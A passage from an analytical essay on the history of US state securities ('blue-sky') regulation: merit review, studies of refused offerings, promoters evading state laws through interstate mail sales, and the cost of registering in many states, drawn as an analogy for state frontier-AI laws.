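In *Demerit in Merit Regulation*, Mofsky and Tollison (1977) pointed out that these rules fell almost entirely on new firms, because established companies had earnings and no recent cheap stock. A new firm could change its finances to satisfy the state, sell its securities in another state, or give up the offering. Small local businesses often couldn't sell in other states because investors there hadn't heard of them.

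Lawyers never agreed on how many states conducted merit review. Campbell quotes a 1986 report in which an American Bar Association subcommittee found merit language in the statutes of "a majority of the states" and conceded that merit review had no universally agreed definition. In 1997 the SEC said that about 40 states conducted merit review. States with merit language in their statutes did not necessarily apply it, and Ress reports that the states that still have merit powers rarely exercise them.

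Some state offices refused offerings freely. In the 1960s a group of securities dealers found 26 national offerings that Wisconsin had refused, most of them by listed companies of blue-chip or nearly blue-chip quality. No other state had refused 20 of the 26. The dealers had an interest in the result, but it seems unlikely that Wisconsin alone would have noticed real problems with those 20.

### Apple, Kaiser-Frazer and DeLorean

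Critics often cite the refusal of Apple's initial public offering in December 1980, when shares sold for $22 each. Braisted wrote twenty years later in *State Registration of Securities* that Texas approved the offering and Massachusetts banned it. Apple did not try to register in Illinois, Michigan, Missouri or Wisconsin, where it faced certain denial. Some investors in states where the shares weren't offered were furious that their regulator had made the decision for them.

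The common story that Massachusetts barred Apple appears to be right, but it leaves out the other states that Apple avoided. A count of formal refusals would include only one for Apple, even though residents of at least five states were shut out of the offering. Any count of refusals, including Mulvey's for Kansas, similarly misses issuers that avoided a state.

Braisted doesn't give the reason for the ban, but it was probably the price. Apple had earned about 24 cents a share in its last financial year, so buyers at $22 were paying roughly 90 times earnings. Under a ceiling of twenty times earnings, Apple would have had to earn $1.10 a share to charge that much. An official applying that rule could have rejected the offering on price alone, without forming an opinion about personal computers.

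The same kind of rule has also blocked offerings by companies that later failed. In 1946 Michigan's securities commissioner banned the sale of shares in Kaiser-Frazer, a new car company that planned to compete with the big three manufacturers. He applied a standard of twenty times earnings and also objected that the founders were risking other people's money and not their own. The SEC let the offering go ahead elsewhere. The shares soon fell and never returned to the offering price, and the company failed a few years later. Virginia's regulators barred the DeLorean Motor Company's first offering after the SEC had cleared it, and DeLorean also collapsed within a few years.

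On paper, all three companies were young, ambitious, and competing against much larger rivals. A formula strict enough to block DeLorean's offering would probably have blocked Apple's too. Judging whether such a formula helped investors requires looking at every offering it blocked.

### Did the refused offerings do worse?

An offering can be risky without being bad. Offerings are bad if someone who buys all of them should expect to earn less than on investments of similar risk. Suppose ten start-ups that were refused registration each sell shares for $1, and eight go to zero, one stays at $1 and one rises to $10. Most people who bought only one of the stocks lost everything, but someone who bought one share of each paid $10 and has $11, so the group was very risky but not a bad deal on average. Merit review is supposed to find unfair offerings, so it should find bad ones, not just risky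 ones.

In 1970, Mofsky proposed a test that would compare the results of two hypothetical investments: $10,000 spread equally across the offerings a state refused over some period, and $10,000 spread across those it accepted. He predicted that strict regulation would do badly on this test.

In 1976 Conrad Goodkind published a study of merit review in Wisconsin. He compared 137 refused issues, which investors could still buy elsewhere, with 211 registered ones over three-year periods starting in 1968, 1969 and 1970. He looked at share price, dividends and book value (a company's assets minus its debts, as recorded in its accounts). After one year the refused issues had done better on price, but after three years they had done worse, and Goodkind concluded that the merit rules worked.

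Mofsky and the economist Robert Tollison then criticized the study on almost every point. They argued that dividends and book value are poor measures of whether shareholders got richer, and that Goodkind had no good reason to prefer three years over one, since many investors sell sooner. The market had boomed in 1968 and slumped in 1969, which would push speculative shares up and then down harder. They also argued that the refused group was almost certainly riskier than the registered group, which included some debt, so the comparison needed an adjustment for risk that Goodkind never made.

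The complaint about time seems weak to me. A price one year into a craze for new issues isn't much of a guide to what a company is worth, and officials have good reason to care about buyers who still hold the shares when the craze ends. The complaint about risk is much more serious. Risky shares do worse than safe ones in a falling market even if their prices were fair at the start, so Goodkind's three-year result is what we would expect if Wisconsin's officials had identified which shares were risky and nothing else.

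Ernest Walker and Beverly Hadaway found a similar pattern in their 1982 study of Texas. The refused group was ahead after the first year, about level in the second and behind in the third. Walker and Hadaway read this as support for the Texas standards. David Brophy and Joseph Verga, of the University of Michigan, used data from six states and found that the refused issues generally did better on price. Braisted, who wanted states to scrap merit review, thought all of this inconclusive at best. He added that a refusal might have hurt a company by cutting off its money, in which case the official would have helped cause the failure that seemed to justify the refusal.

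All these studies also miss offerings that never sold anywhere, since those have no price to follow. These offerings could include the worst frauds, which would make merit review look less useful than it was. They could also include sound businesses that gave up.

### What happened to companies

Economists have also studied how blue-sky laws affected companies that needed money. The most favourable findings come from Agrawal (2013), *The Impact of Investor Protection Law on Corporate Policy and Performance*. He collected accounts and share prices for publicly traded mining companies because mining was notorious for stock fraud. The 2009 version of the study covered 108 companies, mostly with data from 1910 to 1917. States passed their laws in different years, so he could compare changes in companies whose state had just passed one with changes over the same years in companies whose state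 had not.

After a state securities law passed, companies paid out roughly 6 to 13 percent more in dividends and had 10 to 14 percent more stock outstanding. Their total assets grew by at least 19 percent and their market valuations by at least 21.7 percent. Agrawal argues that this happened because investors were more willing to buy stock when they could recover their money from someone who cheated them.

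Two of his checks are clever. Michigan and West Virginia passed laws in 1913, courts struck them down, and both states passed new ones in 1915. Companies there changed only after 1915, which suggests that the laws mattered, rather than a local mining boom that coincided with the first attempt. He also looked at Maine, which punished fraud but did not require advance approval. The effects there were about as large as elsewhere.

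If companies and investors gained as much in Maine, where no official could refuse an offering, as they did in states with merit review, the gains probably came from antifraud authority. But evidence from one state can't show that advance approval added nothing elsewhere.

The study's sample is a bigger weakness. Most of the companies came from a list of mining stocks with published prices in December 1915, which left out companies that had already failed or had never got permission to sell shares. Agrawal also assigned each company to the state where it was incorporated, but the laws governed sales to a state's residents, and a mining company could be incorporated far from its buyers.

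Mahoney and Mei had no records of refused firms either, so they looked for the laws' effect in the total capital of each state's manufacturers, which the census reported every five years. Between 1899 and 1919, that capital grew more slowly in states that passed blue-sky laws than their model predicted it would have without the laws. The effect is clear for the states that acted by 1913 but not statistically distinguishable from zero for the five that followed by 1918. Business failures rose by about 2.6 a year for every 1,000 firms, compared with an average of about 9 before the laws.

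They compared Kansas with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of states without a law whose manufacturing capital per person had tracked that of Kansas up to 1909. By 1914 Kansas was 16 percent below the control. They then repeated the test on each of the 21 comparison states as if it had passed a law, and none showed a gap as large relative to how closely its own control had matched it earlier.

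That number is large, and I doubt that Dolley's refusals account for all of it. Only 62 companies went without approval in the first two years, and the ones we know about were selling land, irrigation schemes and a sanitarium at least as often as factories. The law would have had to scare off many more companies that never applied. That could have happened, as Apple shows, but Mahoney and Mei infer it rather than observe it. The states that passed laws early were also poorer than the others, and their manufacturing had been growing more slowly before 1911, so the model has to correct for both differences. Ress points out that manufacturers' capital in Kansas grew by 129 percent from 1909 to 1919, against 116 percent in New York and 130 percent in Massachusetts. His comparison makes no adjustments, but it suggests that any damage had faded by the end of the decade.

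The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because listed mining companies could benefit from investors' new confidence while start-ups struggled to get permission to sell securities. Mahoney and Mei suggest that officials would be hard on start-ups because they get blamed for approving a fraud but not for a factory that was never built. The same incentive would apply to state officials approving AI models, although a wrongly approved model could do far more damage than a worthless share.

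Mahoney and Mei avoid condemning the modern laws, which mostly require disclosure to investors. They cite a 2018 study by Brüggemann and colleagues, which found that small companies' shares were easier to trade in states with stricter rules.

### Bad offerings or only risky ones?

Officials clearly could identify risky offerings, because their formulas essentially singled out young companies with little profit. But nobody has shown that they could identify bad offerings among companies that were telling the truth. A proper test would match each refused offering with an accepted one of the same age, size and industry, and follow both for a decade. None of the studies did this, and the Kaiser-Frazer and Apple cases don't settle the question, so the formulas remain unproven.

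Officials were better at finding lies. The battery, the banana land and Moun Day's water rights were all exposed once somebody checked a claim, and officials could have made the same checks under a law that only punished fraud. But registration brought the battery to their attention before Kansans had invested in it. Moun Day had filed nothing, so Peterson's investigation began two years late, with letters from people who had already paid.

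## How did sellers evade state registration by selling across state lines?

Kansas could prosecute Don Moun Day, who never applied for a permit, because he lived and worked in Topeka. If he had mailed his land contracts from an office in New York, Kansas officials would have had almost no way to bring him before a Kansas court, even if they knew all about him. Many promoters in the 1920s sold securities by mail from other states, and the rules on contracts and extradition helped them.

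### What the Supreme Court upheld

The Geiger-Jones Company, a dealer in industrial stocks in Ohio, had about 11,000 regular customers there and in other states. Ohio required dealers to get a licence and renew it every year, and the state's banking superintendent could refuse one to a dealer with a bad business reputation. The company sued, arguing among other things that the law burdened interstate commerce, and a federal court blocked enforcement. In January 1917, in *Hall v. Geiger-Jones Co.*, the Supreme Court reversed the ruling with one justice dissenting.

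Justice McKenna's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, treated the licence as an ordinary use of the police power, a state's general power to protect the public. He reasoned that Ohio's law burdened interstate commerce only indirectly, because it applied to dealers who disposed of securities "within this state". Anyone could still bring stock into Ohio, and the law had no effect until somebody tried to sell the stock there. States could impose such an indirect burden if Congress had not acted. On the same day the Court upheld a South Dakota law and, in *Merrick v. Halsey & Co* (1917), a Michigan law for the same reasons.

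McKenna raised the hard question of when a security from another state leaves interstate commerce and comes under the state's control, but wrote that "we may pass" over the answer. He could do so because the securities in the Ohio case had already reached dealers there. The Court did not have to decide what Ohio could do about a seller who had no dealer in the state and wrote directly to its residents.

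### How a mail sale worked

The Department of Commerce's *A Study of the Economic and Legal Aspects of the Proposed Federal Securities Act* (1933), printed with that year's Senate hearings, describes the usual method, which relied on an old rule of contract law that a sale takes place where the offer is accepted. Suppose a New York promoter wants to sell shares to a farmer in Illinois, which requires permission for the sale.

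1. The promoter mails the farmer a circular that praises the company but makes no offer. It says that a sale takes effect only when the New York office accepts the order by mail or telegram.
2. The farmer sends in an order with a cheque. Legally, the farmer has now made the offer.
3. The New York office accepts, so the sale takes place in New York.
4. Illinois officials hear about it, but their law covers sales in Illinois. New York's law covers this sale, and it does not require advance approval.

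The department overstated the promoter's legal immunity when it called it "beyond question". Mahoney and Mei describe the place-of-acceptance rule as the most common answer but not a universally accepted one. States had also tried to get around the rule by defining "sale" broadly. Smith explained in *The Relation of Federal and State Securities Laws* (1937) that their statutes usually included offers, requests for offers and any attempt to sell. Under that wording, the circular itself could be a sale in Illinois, but lawyers could still argue about whether a legislature had meant to cover a letter from another state. The wording of New York's AI act is similarly broad.

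A broad definition could make the promoter guilty of an Illinois crime, but Illinois still had to get him into court. States could demand the return of people who had fled from justice, but this did not cover a promoter who had never been to Illinois. The department pointed out that this limit protected even a careless dealer who mailed a real offer that the customer accepted in Illinois.

Courts generally let buyers cancel an illegal sale and reclaim their money, but the farmer had to find a promoter who still had the money and probably sue him in New York. Federal prosecutors could also charge mail fraud, as they did with Moun Day, but they had to prove the fraud because selling without a state's permission was not a federal crime.

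Selling across state lines did not help a company avoid registration if it had people or property in the buyer's state. Mahoney and Mei read the Missouri bank commissioner's letters from the early twentieth century and found investors, lawyers and accountants asking whether particular companies had clearance. The commissioner could therefore easily learn that a local company had skipped registration. The law was hardest to avoid for businesses like the Topeka bakery, which needed local investors and could not move to New York.

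### What the investment bankers' lawyers advised

As early as 1915, the Investment Bankers Association, which represented the larger securities firms, told members they could "ignore" every blue-sky law if they sold by mail to customers in other states, according to Seligman's *The Changing Nature of Federal Regulation* (2001). Seligman quotes only the word "ignore" and gives no source for the statement.

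Lawyers' letters quoted by the Department of Commerce broadly support this account, but are more cautiously worded. On February 6, 1917, fifteen days after the Supreme Court's decisions, attorneys for the Investment Bankers Association (IBA) wrote to it that the only safe reading was that a state could make it a crime to offer or sell securities there, even if the seller acted from outside the state. They also repeated, "for such comfort as it may carry", an earlier opinion that a person who committed such a crime from outside the state could not be extradited. The department traced that opinion to an IBA bulletin of July 1913.

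So the attorneys told the bankers that mail sales might well be illegal but that the buyer's state would struggle to punish the sellers. A banker could reasonably have concluded that he could ignore the law, though a firm with a reputation to protect might have been less comfortable with this advice than a swindler.

The IBA's members also feared having to meet different licensing rules in ten or twenty states, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump*. Between 1913 and 1917 the association drafted a model law that would punish fraud without requiring registration, and urged states to adopt it. The campaign was most successful in states where the association had many members.

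### New York and the other gaps

The SEC Historical Society also reports that the IBA fought a blue-sky proposal in New York in 1913. In 1921 the legislature passed the Martin Act, mainly an antifraud law, which let the attorney general investigate suspected fraud, subpoena witnesses and records, stop further sales and prosecute. Smith called it a "modified" fraud law because dealers selling to the public also had to file certain statements and notices. In the terms used for AI filings, New York had identity and notice filings backed by strong antifraud authority, but no merit review.

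New Jersey, Maryland and Delaware also relied on fraud laws. Clarence Lea, a congressman from California, said that such a law "locks the door after the horse is gone". Still, New York's fraud bureau recovered about $3.25 million for victims in 1930. An official in New York City's financial fraud bureau said that many swindlers set aside between a tenth and a third of their takings to refund buyers who complained. A buyer who got a refund often stopped cooperating, and the prosecution collapsed.

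New York's decision affected buyers far outside the state, because under the usual contract rule New York law covered sales that its dealers made by mail to people in Kansas or Illinois. Those buyers had no vote in New York, and their own legislatures had often chosen much stricter rules.

Promoters could move to places with no blue-sky law, such as Nevada and the District of Columbia. A Senate subcommittee found that people in the District had issued or sold about $100 million of securities over six or seven years, a large part of them dubious. Before Massachusetts passed its law in 1921, a commission there complained that promoters driven out of other states were flocking to it. Some legislatures deliberately kept their laws lenient to attract industry.

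In 1930, after eight years of work, a national conference of state law commissioners approved a uniform securities act, but no state had adopted it when the Commerce Department wrote its study. The department doubted the act could have solved the problem anyway, because promoters could have operated from any single state that refused to join.

Most state offices were also underfunded, according to DRE. Officials could report real successes, but only for the sales they could see. Wisconsin said in 1926 that it had half as many dealers in low-grade securities as in 1919, and that the money spent on what they sold had fallen by 75 percent. Some of the money that no longer went to these dealers may have gone to dealers in other states, but Wisconsin had no good way to count it.

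### The bills that would have backed up the states

Congress could solve the extradition problem because federal prosecutors could pursue sellers across state lines. In 1921 the House held long hearings on a bill from Edward Denison, an Illinois congressman, that would have made it a federal offence to use the mails or interstate commerce to sell securities in a state in breach of that state's law. Each state would have kept its own rules, but a federal prosecutor could have charged the New York promoter in the earlier example with ignoring the Illinois registration requirement, without proving that the shares were a fraud.

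Officials from 38 states sent letters recommending federal legislation. The IBA's lawyers accepted at the hearing that Congress could regulate interstate sales of securities, but argued that it could not pass that power to the states by banning whatever each state chose to ban. They relied on *Knickerbocker Ice Co. v. Stewart* (1920), in which the Supreme Court had stopped Congress from applying state workers' compensation laws to maritime cases.

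The Commerce Department thought the precedent could be distinguished because maritime law had always had a special international character, and because the Court had already let Congress apply state prohibition laws to liquor arriving from other states. The liquor ruling seems the closer comparison, since Congress had used its power over interstate commerce to stop sellers from getting around a state's ban.

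There was also some doubt about whether securities counted as interstate commerce. Goralnik's *Securities as Subjects of Interstate Commerce*, a student note written soon after the 1933 act, set out the conflicting cases. The Supreme Court had held that insurance policies were not articles of commerce, and later said much the same about negotiable notes. But it had decided in 1903 that lottery tickets were, and two lower federal courts had said in 1914 that stocks and bonds were too.

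The House passed Denison's bill almost unanimously, but the Senate Judiciary Committee never reported it out. The Commerce Department did not give the committee's reasons. The constitutional objections may have given senators a respectable excuse for not acting, and the investment bankers had an obvious interest in keeping state registration from becoming enforceable across state lines.

People who wanted federal action also disagreed about what kind:

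- **The Taylor bill (1919)** would have made the officers, directors and promoters of companies selling stock across state lines file signed statements with the Treasury. Buyers could have recovered their money if the statements were materially false. President Wilson, Treasury Secretary Carter Glass and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supported it.
- **The Volstead bill**, from the same Congress, would have let the US attorney general investigate fraud and order sales to stop, much as New York's attorney general soon could. The IBA's lawyers favoured it.

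Both bills died in committee. The investment bankers had supported a bill that punished fraud and opposed one that would have given force to a state's refusal. They had taken the same position in the state legislatures.

More bills of all three types followed, particularly in the Congress of 1931 to 1933. One from Fiorello LaGuardia of New York would have barred real estate securities from the mails unless the owner swore to the property's valuation. The Securities Act of 1933 came closest to Taylor's approach, and Congress left the states to enforce their own registration laws.

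### How much did evasion cost investors?

Goralnik blamed interstate mail sales for the wholesale evasion of state laws. He wrote that Americans had been "fleeced" of $25 billion in the previous decade, an estimate he took from a 1933 Senate report. It is the loss figure most often cited for the 1920s.

The $25 billion estimate of losses looks too neat to be a count of frauds. It is exactly half of the Commerce Department's $50 billion total for new stocks and bonds issued from 1919 to 1931, which the department based on a financial newspaper's monthly totals. The estimate also dates from 1933, when the Depression had ruined many honest companies, so it probably includes losses from bad luck and bad judgment as well as fraud. The department said only that "a considerable portion" of the $50 billion had gone into securities of little or no value.

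While promoting his bill, Taylor had said that something like $500 million a year of the wildest speculative stock was being sold, a very large part of it worthless. Over the thirteen years the Commerce Department counted, that would come to $6.5 billion, about a quarter of the $25 billion, even if buyers had lost every dollar. Taylor was guessing, and he was doing so before the boom of the late 1920s. But his description fits the promoters who depended on the mails better than the larger figure does. In March 1919 the magazine *World's Work* listed more than 1,000 oil, mining and industrial companies with no legitimate prospects, organised just to sell stock.

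Evasion by mail can't explain all of Taylor's figure either, because some of these promoters sold through agents in states with weak laws, and some fooled officials who reviewed their offerings. If Taylor was roughly right, mail evasion probably accounted for a few billion dollars of losses at most. That was still a lot of money, especially for people who had swapped wartime government bonds for worthless shares.

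Many of the other losses came from securities that states had chosen not to review. Legislatures had exempted stocks listed on an exchange, as well as securities of public utilities and of companies under federal banking regulators. California's law also exempted railroads and insurance companies. Someone in Ohio who bought a listed stock in 1929 could lose nearly everything without ever dealing with a mail-order promoter. Denison's bill would not have helped that buyer, because it would only have enforced state rules that already allowed the sale.

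Legislators had some reason to think that others were checking these companies. According to an FTC working paper, the New York Stock Exchange was adopting disclosure requirements before 1933, and the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, began a mandatory disclosure programme for railroads in 1920. But disclosure could not stop investors from paying too much for shares. State officials with merit review powers could have objected to the price, but they had often given up that power over the largest companies.

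## What did registering in fifty states cost, and did coordination reduce it?

The promoters who sold by mail in the 1920s paid nothing to register, so the costs fell on companies that obeyed the law. After 1933, a company selling to the public nationwide had to satisfy the SEC as well as more than fifty state and territorial laws. Nobody seems to have calculated the total cost. The evidence consists of a few counts of filings, one lawyer's comparison of hours worked, and many complaints.

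The SEC (1997) collected many of the complaints for a report to Congress on how uniform the states' requirements had become. It surveyed 1,890 issuers, brokerage firms and law firms, and 100 answered. People with a bad experience had more reason to reply, so the survey is a better guide to the kinds of cost than to how common each one was.

### Where the money went

Filing fees were the most obvious cost. If a state objected to an offering, or had not finished its review when the company needed to start selling, the company usually withdrew its filing there and lost the fee.

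Lawyers had to research each state's rules before they could file anything. Douglas Pollitt, responding for the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel, compared the state-law work on a private offering under Rule 506 before and after Congress ended state registration of such offerings in 1996. The work took 146 hours before the change and 41.7 hours after, a fall of 71 percent. This is one lawyer's comparison, and the two offerings may have differed in other ways.

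The remaining 41.7 hours were needed even though the states could by then ask only for notice and a fee. Most wanted the notice within 15 days of the first sale, but a few wanted it before any sale, and others allowed up to 60 days. Some also asked for extra documents. A lawyer still had to check every state to find the exceptions.

Registering in many states also caused delays. Obie Media tried to register its first public offering in about 20 states. As the sale date approached, Montana regulators would not respond, and the company pulled out of some states because they had not finished their reviews or wanted burdensome extra disclosures.

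States also set different conditions. One offering went to 15 states, three of which raised merit objections, and the issuer withdrew from two of those three after failing to reach agreement. In another offering, ten of 21 states required an escrow, in which a third party holds shares or money until the company meets some condition, and the escrow periods varied. Cragar Industries told the SEC that the comments it received were "almost totally unrelated from state to state". A company could sometimes satisfy every state by following the strictest one, for example by accepting the longest escrow, but that state then effectively set the terms for buyers in all the others.

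Finally, state registration prevented some offerings. The brokerage firm J.C. Bradford handled new issues only if they would trade on an exchange or on Nasdaq's main market, because state exemptions covered those. Another firm, Spelman, said it might stop handling offerings under $10 million. Neither firm could say how many companies went without money as a result.

### The same bill for a small company and a large one

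Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that fees and lawyers cost $5,000 per state, whatever the size of the offering. The first two rows use the smallest and largest numbers of states in which any Regulation A issuer that GAO interviewed had registered.

| States | Total cost | Share of a $2 million offering | Share of a $200 million offering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $15,000 | 0.75% | 0.0075% |
| 11 | $55,000 | 2.75% | 0.0275% |
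| 50 | $250,000 | 12.5% | 0.125% |

The small company pays a hundred times as large a share of its offering. Fees that rise with the size of the offering would narrow the gap but not close it, because a lawyer needs about as long to read Ohio's rules for a small client as for a big one.

The gap was probably wider than the table shows. A company raising $200 million would often have shares on a national exchange, and 46 states exempted such companies even before 1996. If it had to register only in the other four, it would have paid $20,000, or 0.01 percent of what it raised. Campbell made a similar point about the years after 1996, when General Motors could sell $100 million of securities under one set of rules but a small company raising $100,000 in three neighbouring states had to follow four sets.

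Fixed costs also discouraged companies from entering states where they expected to sell little. An issuer that will spend at most 5 percent of its proceeds on registration must expect at least $100,000 of sales in a state to justify paying $5,000 there. The Topeka bakery wanted to raise only $50,000 in total, so registering in Missouri alone would have taken a tenth of that.

"Testing the waters" was a sensible partial remedy for this. It let a company ask investors whether they were interested before it paid for the full paperwork. The SEC allowed this for Regulation A offerings in 1992, but in 1997 only 17 states told the SEC that they had adopted similar provisions.

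### Why companies stopped using Regulation A

Regulation A offerings needed both SEC clearance and, in most cases, state registration. Companies filed 15 in fiscal year 1992, 116 in 1997 and 19 in 2011. The SEC cleared 57 in 1998 and one in 2011. GAO found more than 15,500 filings for offerings of up to $5 million in 2010 and 2011 under Regulation D, the group of federal exemptions that includes Rule 506, while the SEC cleared eight Regulation A offerings in the same two years.

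State registration can't be the whole explanation for the decline in Regulation A offerings, because states were also registering them while their number was rising. That rise came after the SEC raised the ceiling on their size from $1.5 million to $5 million. From 1996, a company could skip state registration entirely by using Rule 506 instead.

Campbell (2016), in *The Role of Blue Sky Laws After NSMIA and the JOBS Act*, blames the states for most of the damage. He argues that federal disclosure rules and federal and state antifraud laws already protected investors, so fifty more registration systems added cost but no material protection. He wants Congress to end state registration and the states to spend the money on prosecuting fraud instead.

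State regulators answered this kind of criticism in a June 2012 letter to GAO. Jack Herstein, then president of NASAA, wrote that companies avoided Regulation A mainly because it was a "mini-public offering", with heavy legal and accounting costs from both federal and state requirements. He said Rule 506 was more popular because nobody reviewed those offerings, and that they appeared every year on NASAA's list of top frauds. He cited Medical Capital Holdings, which the SEC had accused of selling hundreds of millions of dollars of fraudulent securities under the rule. He thought it was impossible to isolate the effect of state law.

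He was largely right about Regulation A. The SEC's review averaged 228 days, and the people GAO interviewed did not agree on a main cause of the exemption's low use. According to *Small Business Capital Formation* (2023), cleared filings rose from about eight a year before the JOBS Act to more than 160 in 2022. By then the larger offerings no longer needed state registration, but the limit on offering size had also risen at least tenfold. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Aren't Reg A Offerings More Popular Among Small Businesses?* (2023) reports that the perceived cost still deterred small companies, which suggests that state registration was not the only obstacle.

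A better test is Rule 504, which then covered offerings of up to $1 million. The SEC did not review these offerings and required only a notice, but the states usually required registration, so federal review can't explain why companies avoided the rule. Campbell found that over 25 months from 2008 to 2010, about 79 percent of Regulation D offerings of $1 million or less used Rule 506 instead.

In exchange, most of these companies gave up selling to the general public. About 88 percent of the small Rule 506 offerings went only to accredited investors, who are mostly institutions and people with high incomes or more than $1 million in wealth. Campbell estimates that about 5 percent of the population qualifies, so a bakery that sold shares only to accredited investors would have to refuse investments from most of its own customers.

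Some companies would have preferred a few rich investors to a few hundred small ones anyway, so the 79 percent overstates the effect of state registration. But so many probably wouldn't have accepted the restriction if registering with the states had been cheap. Herstein's list of frauds doesn't show whether they should have been allowed to use the exemption, because he gave no fraud rate, and the most widely used exemption will tend to appear on such a list even if its rate is ordinary.

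### Five attempts at uniformity

State regulators knew about the cost and tried for decades to reduce it. Most of the usage data in the table comes from Campbell, who called and emailed state offices to get it.

| Attempt | States that joined | Use by companies |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Securities Act (1956) | About 40 jurisdictions adopted some version | No count |
| Uniform Limited Offering Exemption (1983) | About 30, many with changes | No count |
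| Small Company Offering Registration (SCOR) form | About 45 jurisdictions by 2015 | Coordinated filings nationwide: 3 in 2012, 5 in 2013, 1 in 2014 |
| Coordinated review of ordinary share offerings | 37 of 43 eligible states by 1997, later all but two | 17 completed by late 1999; 1 filed in 2012–2014 |
| Coordinated review for Regulation A (2014) | 49 of NASAA's 53 members | 10 filed by June 2016 |

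The most useful part of the Uniform Securities Act was registration by coordination. An issuer could reuse its SEC filing, and if it met the act's conditions, its state registration took effect at the same moment as the federal one. State officials could still object, and the issuer had to be registering fully with the SEC, so Regulation A issuers generally could not use coordination.

The act also had an exemption for very small offerings, but state legislatures kept changing it. In 2000 Campbell compared ten states. Louisiana had no such exemption. Massachusetts counted the people who received an offer, seven states counted buyers, and Maine counted the stockholders a company had after the offering. Maryland allowed up to ten buyers and Illinois up to 35, so a company that sold to 20 people in each state was exempt in Illinois but potentially breaking the law in Maryland.

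The Uniform Limited Offering Exemption was supposed to exempt offerings in every state if they were already exempt under Rule 505 or 506, but states again added their own conditions. For an unmarried, non-accredited investor whose only assets were a house, its furnishings and $200,000, Kansas presumed that an investment of up to $40,000 was suitable, while Massachusetts presumed this only up to $20,000. In 1987 the law professor Therese Maynard concluded that the states' changes had left issuers with the same confusing array of exemptions as before. Congress made the exemption unnecessary for Rule 506 offerings in 1996, and the SEC repealed Rule 505 in 2016.

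SCOR, a question-and-answer form that a business could fill in and send to most states, looked like the best option for small companies. In some regions, one state would review the form for the others. Campbell, who had written registration statements himself, counted 118 items on it. He expected an offering that used it to cost at least $30,000 before sales commissions, and thought it might cost more than $50,000. At $50,000, a company raising $500,000 would spend a tenth of the money it raised. States also changed the rules. NASAA's version required a share price of at least $1 and Maryland's required at least $5, so a company selling shares at $3 needed a different plan for Maryland.

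Coordinated review came closest to fixing the problem of separate reviews by each state. In the version for ordinary share offerings, the issuer sent one application to every state where it wanted to sell. Arizona then picked two lead states, one that conducted merit review and one that reviewed only disclosure. The other states had ten days to comment, and the lead states sent the issuer a single letter. Once the lead states were satisfied, every participating state cleared the offering.

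But each state kept its own law, and its examiners could still raise points that the issuer had to settle with them directly. The procedure also suited few companies, because those listed on the big exchanges did not need it after 1996 and the smallest could not afford a full public offering.

States adopted these schemes much more readily than companies used them. Some state administrators told GAO that they had not used SCOR or regional reviews for Regulation A because so few companies filed, so low use doesn't prove that coordination was useless. One law firm that took a small offering through a joint Kansas and Missouri review called the process "extremely professional and timely". Companies had filed for ten coordinated Regulation A reviews by June 2016, which compares fairly well with the 37 lower-tier offerings filed with the SEC in roughly the same period, and some of those 37 issuers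 probably wanted to sell in only one state.

No measurement shows that coordination cut the cost of registering in many states. The one clear measured saving, Pollitt's 104 hours, came from Congress removing the states' power to register the offering. The coordination schemes mostly standardised forms and timetables, and left in place the differences in what states would accept.

### Estimates for AI

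Companies and trade groups now make the same complaint about state AI laws, and some have put numbers on it. The numbers are large, but they mostly measure something other than the cost of laws that differ:

- ACT | The App Association (2025), a trade group for small software companies, cites an EU-funded study that put compliance at 17.22 percent of the cost of building a regulated AI system. The study was about the EU's own AI rules, which apply across the whole Union. It estimated what one demanding law would cost, so it can't show what fifty different ones would add.
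- Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection by the Common Sense Institute, a research group, that Colorado's 2024 AI law would cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output. The Chamber has also estimated the cost of imposing comprehensive AI regulation nationwide. Colorado's law was about discrimination by AI systems and would have reached far more businesses than the frontier-model laws do. Crenshaw also counts more than 1,100 AI bills introduced in 2025, but a company doesn't have to comply with a bill until it passes.
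- *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, a LessWrong post, examines a study of new rules under California's privacy law. The first-year costs add up to about $3.4 billion, of which cybersecurity audits are $2 billion and rules on automated decisions $835 million. The post criticises the study for averaging low, medium and high guesses about how many businesses would have to comply.
- CCIA, a technology industry association, expects $561 billion in extra federal revenue if Congress preempts state AI laws. That depends on how much AI will raise economic growth and how much state laws would slow it, and neither is known. It isn't an estimate of developers' costs.

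The largest cost estimates come from organisations that want Congress to act against state laws, so their assumptions are worth checking closely. For the frontier-model laws, it is more useful to separate the cost of filing the same information many times from the cost of meeting conflicting requirements.

### Paperwork and conflicting demands

Suppose a large frontier developer spends 200 hours a year on each state's statements, summaries and reports, at $800 an hour, and reuses none of the work. That would cost $160,000 per state, or $480,000 for California, New York and Illinois. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for the heavier duties, this is less than 0.1 percent of revenue. If all fifty states passed similar laws, the cost would be $8 million, or 1.6 percent of revenue. The true cost should be well below that, because the existing laws are nearly identical and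 the company could reuse most of its text.

Fees could matter more. New York and Illinois charge developers for the cost of running their AI offices. If all fifty states charged each developer a hypothetical $500,000 a year, the total would be $25 million. That is 5 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold and 0.025 percent for one with $100 billion, so fees would weigh more heavily on the smaller company, as they did on small securities issuers. A state could avoid this by basing each developer's share on its revenue.

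A company can't satisfy conflicting state demands by sending another copy of the same filing. Suppose one state required developers to keep users' conversations for five years, so that officials could investigate incidents, and another required them to delete the conversations after 30 days. A developer would have to work out where each user was and run two systems. The current frontier-model laws don't conflict in this way. Their deadlines for incident reports differ, but a company that meets the shortest one meets them all. Illinois also requires an audit, which adds cost but doesn't conflict with the other two laws.

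A state's power to delay releases would cost companies much more than any of the filings. If a new model would bring in $50 million a month, a 60-day review in a single state would postpone about $100 million of revenue for a company that released everywhere on the same day, around two hundred times the $480,000 cost of the paperwork. The company could release in the other states first, as issuers did when a state was slow, but then it would need a way to keep the model out of the slow state.

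### Do the laws hurt smaller developers?

Fortune's commentary *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) argues that differing state rules favor the largest companies, whose compliance departments are bigger than many entire start-ups. It describes the expense of complying as manageable for them but an insurmountable barrier for a new company. The same fixed-cost argument was made about state securities registration, and the securities record supports it.

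States exempted the largest issuers from securities registration and left the small ones to pay, whereas the heavier duties in the frontier-model laws start at $500 million in revenue. A start-up that only builds products on another company's model has no duties under these laws. One that trains a frontier model has only the lighter duties and does not pay for the regulator.

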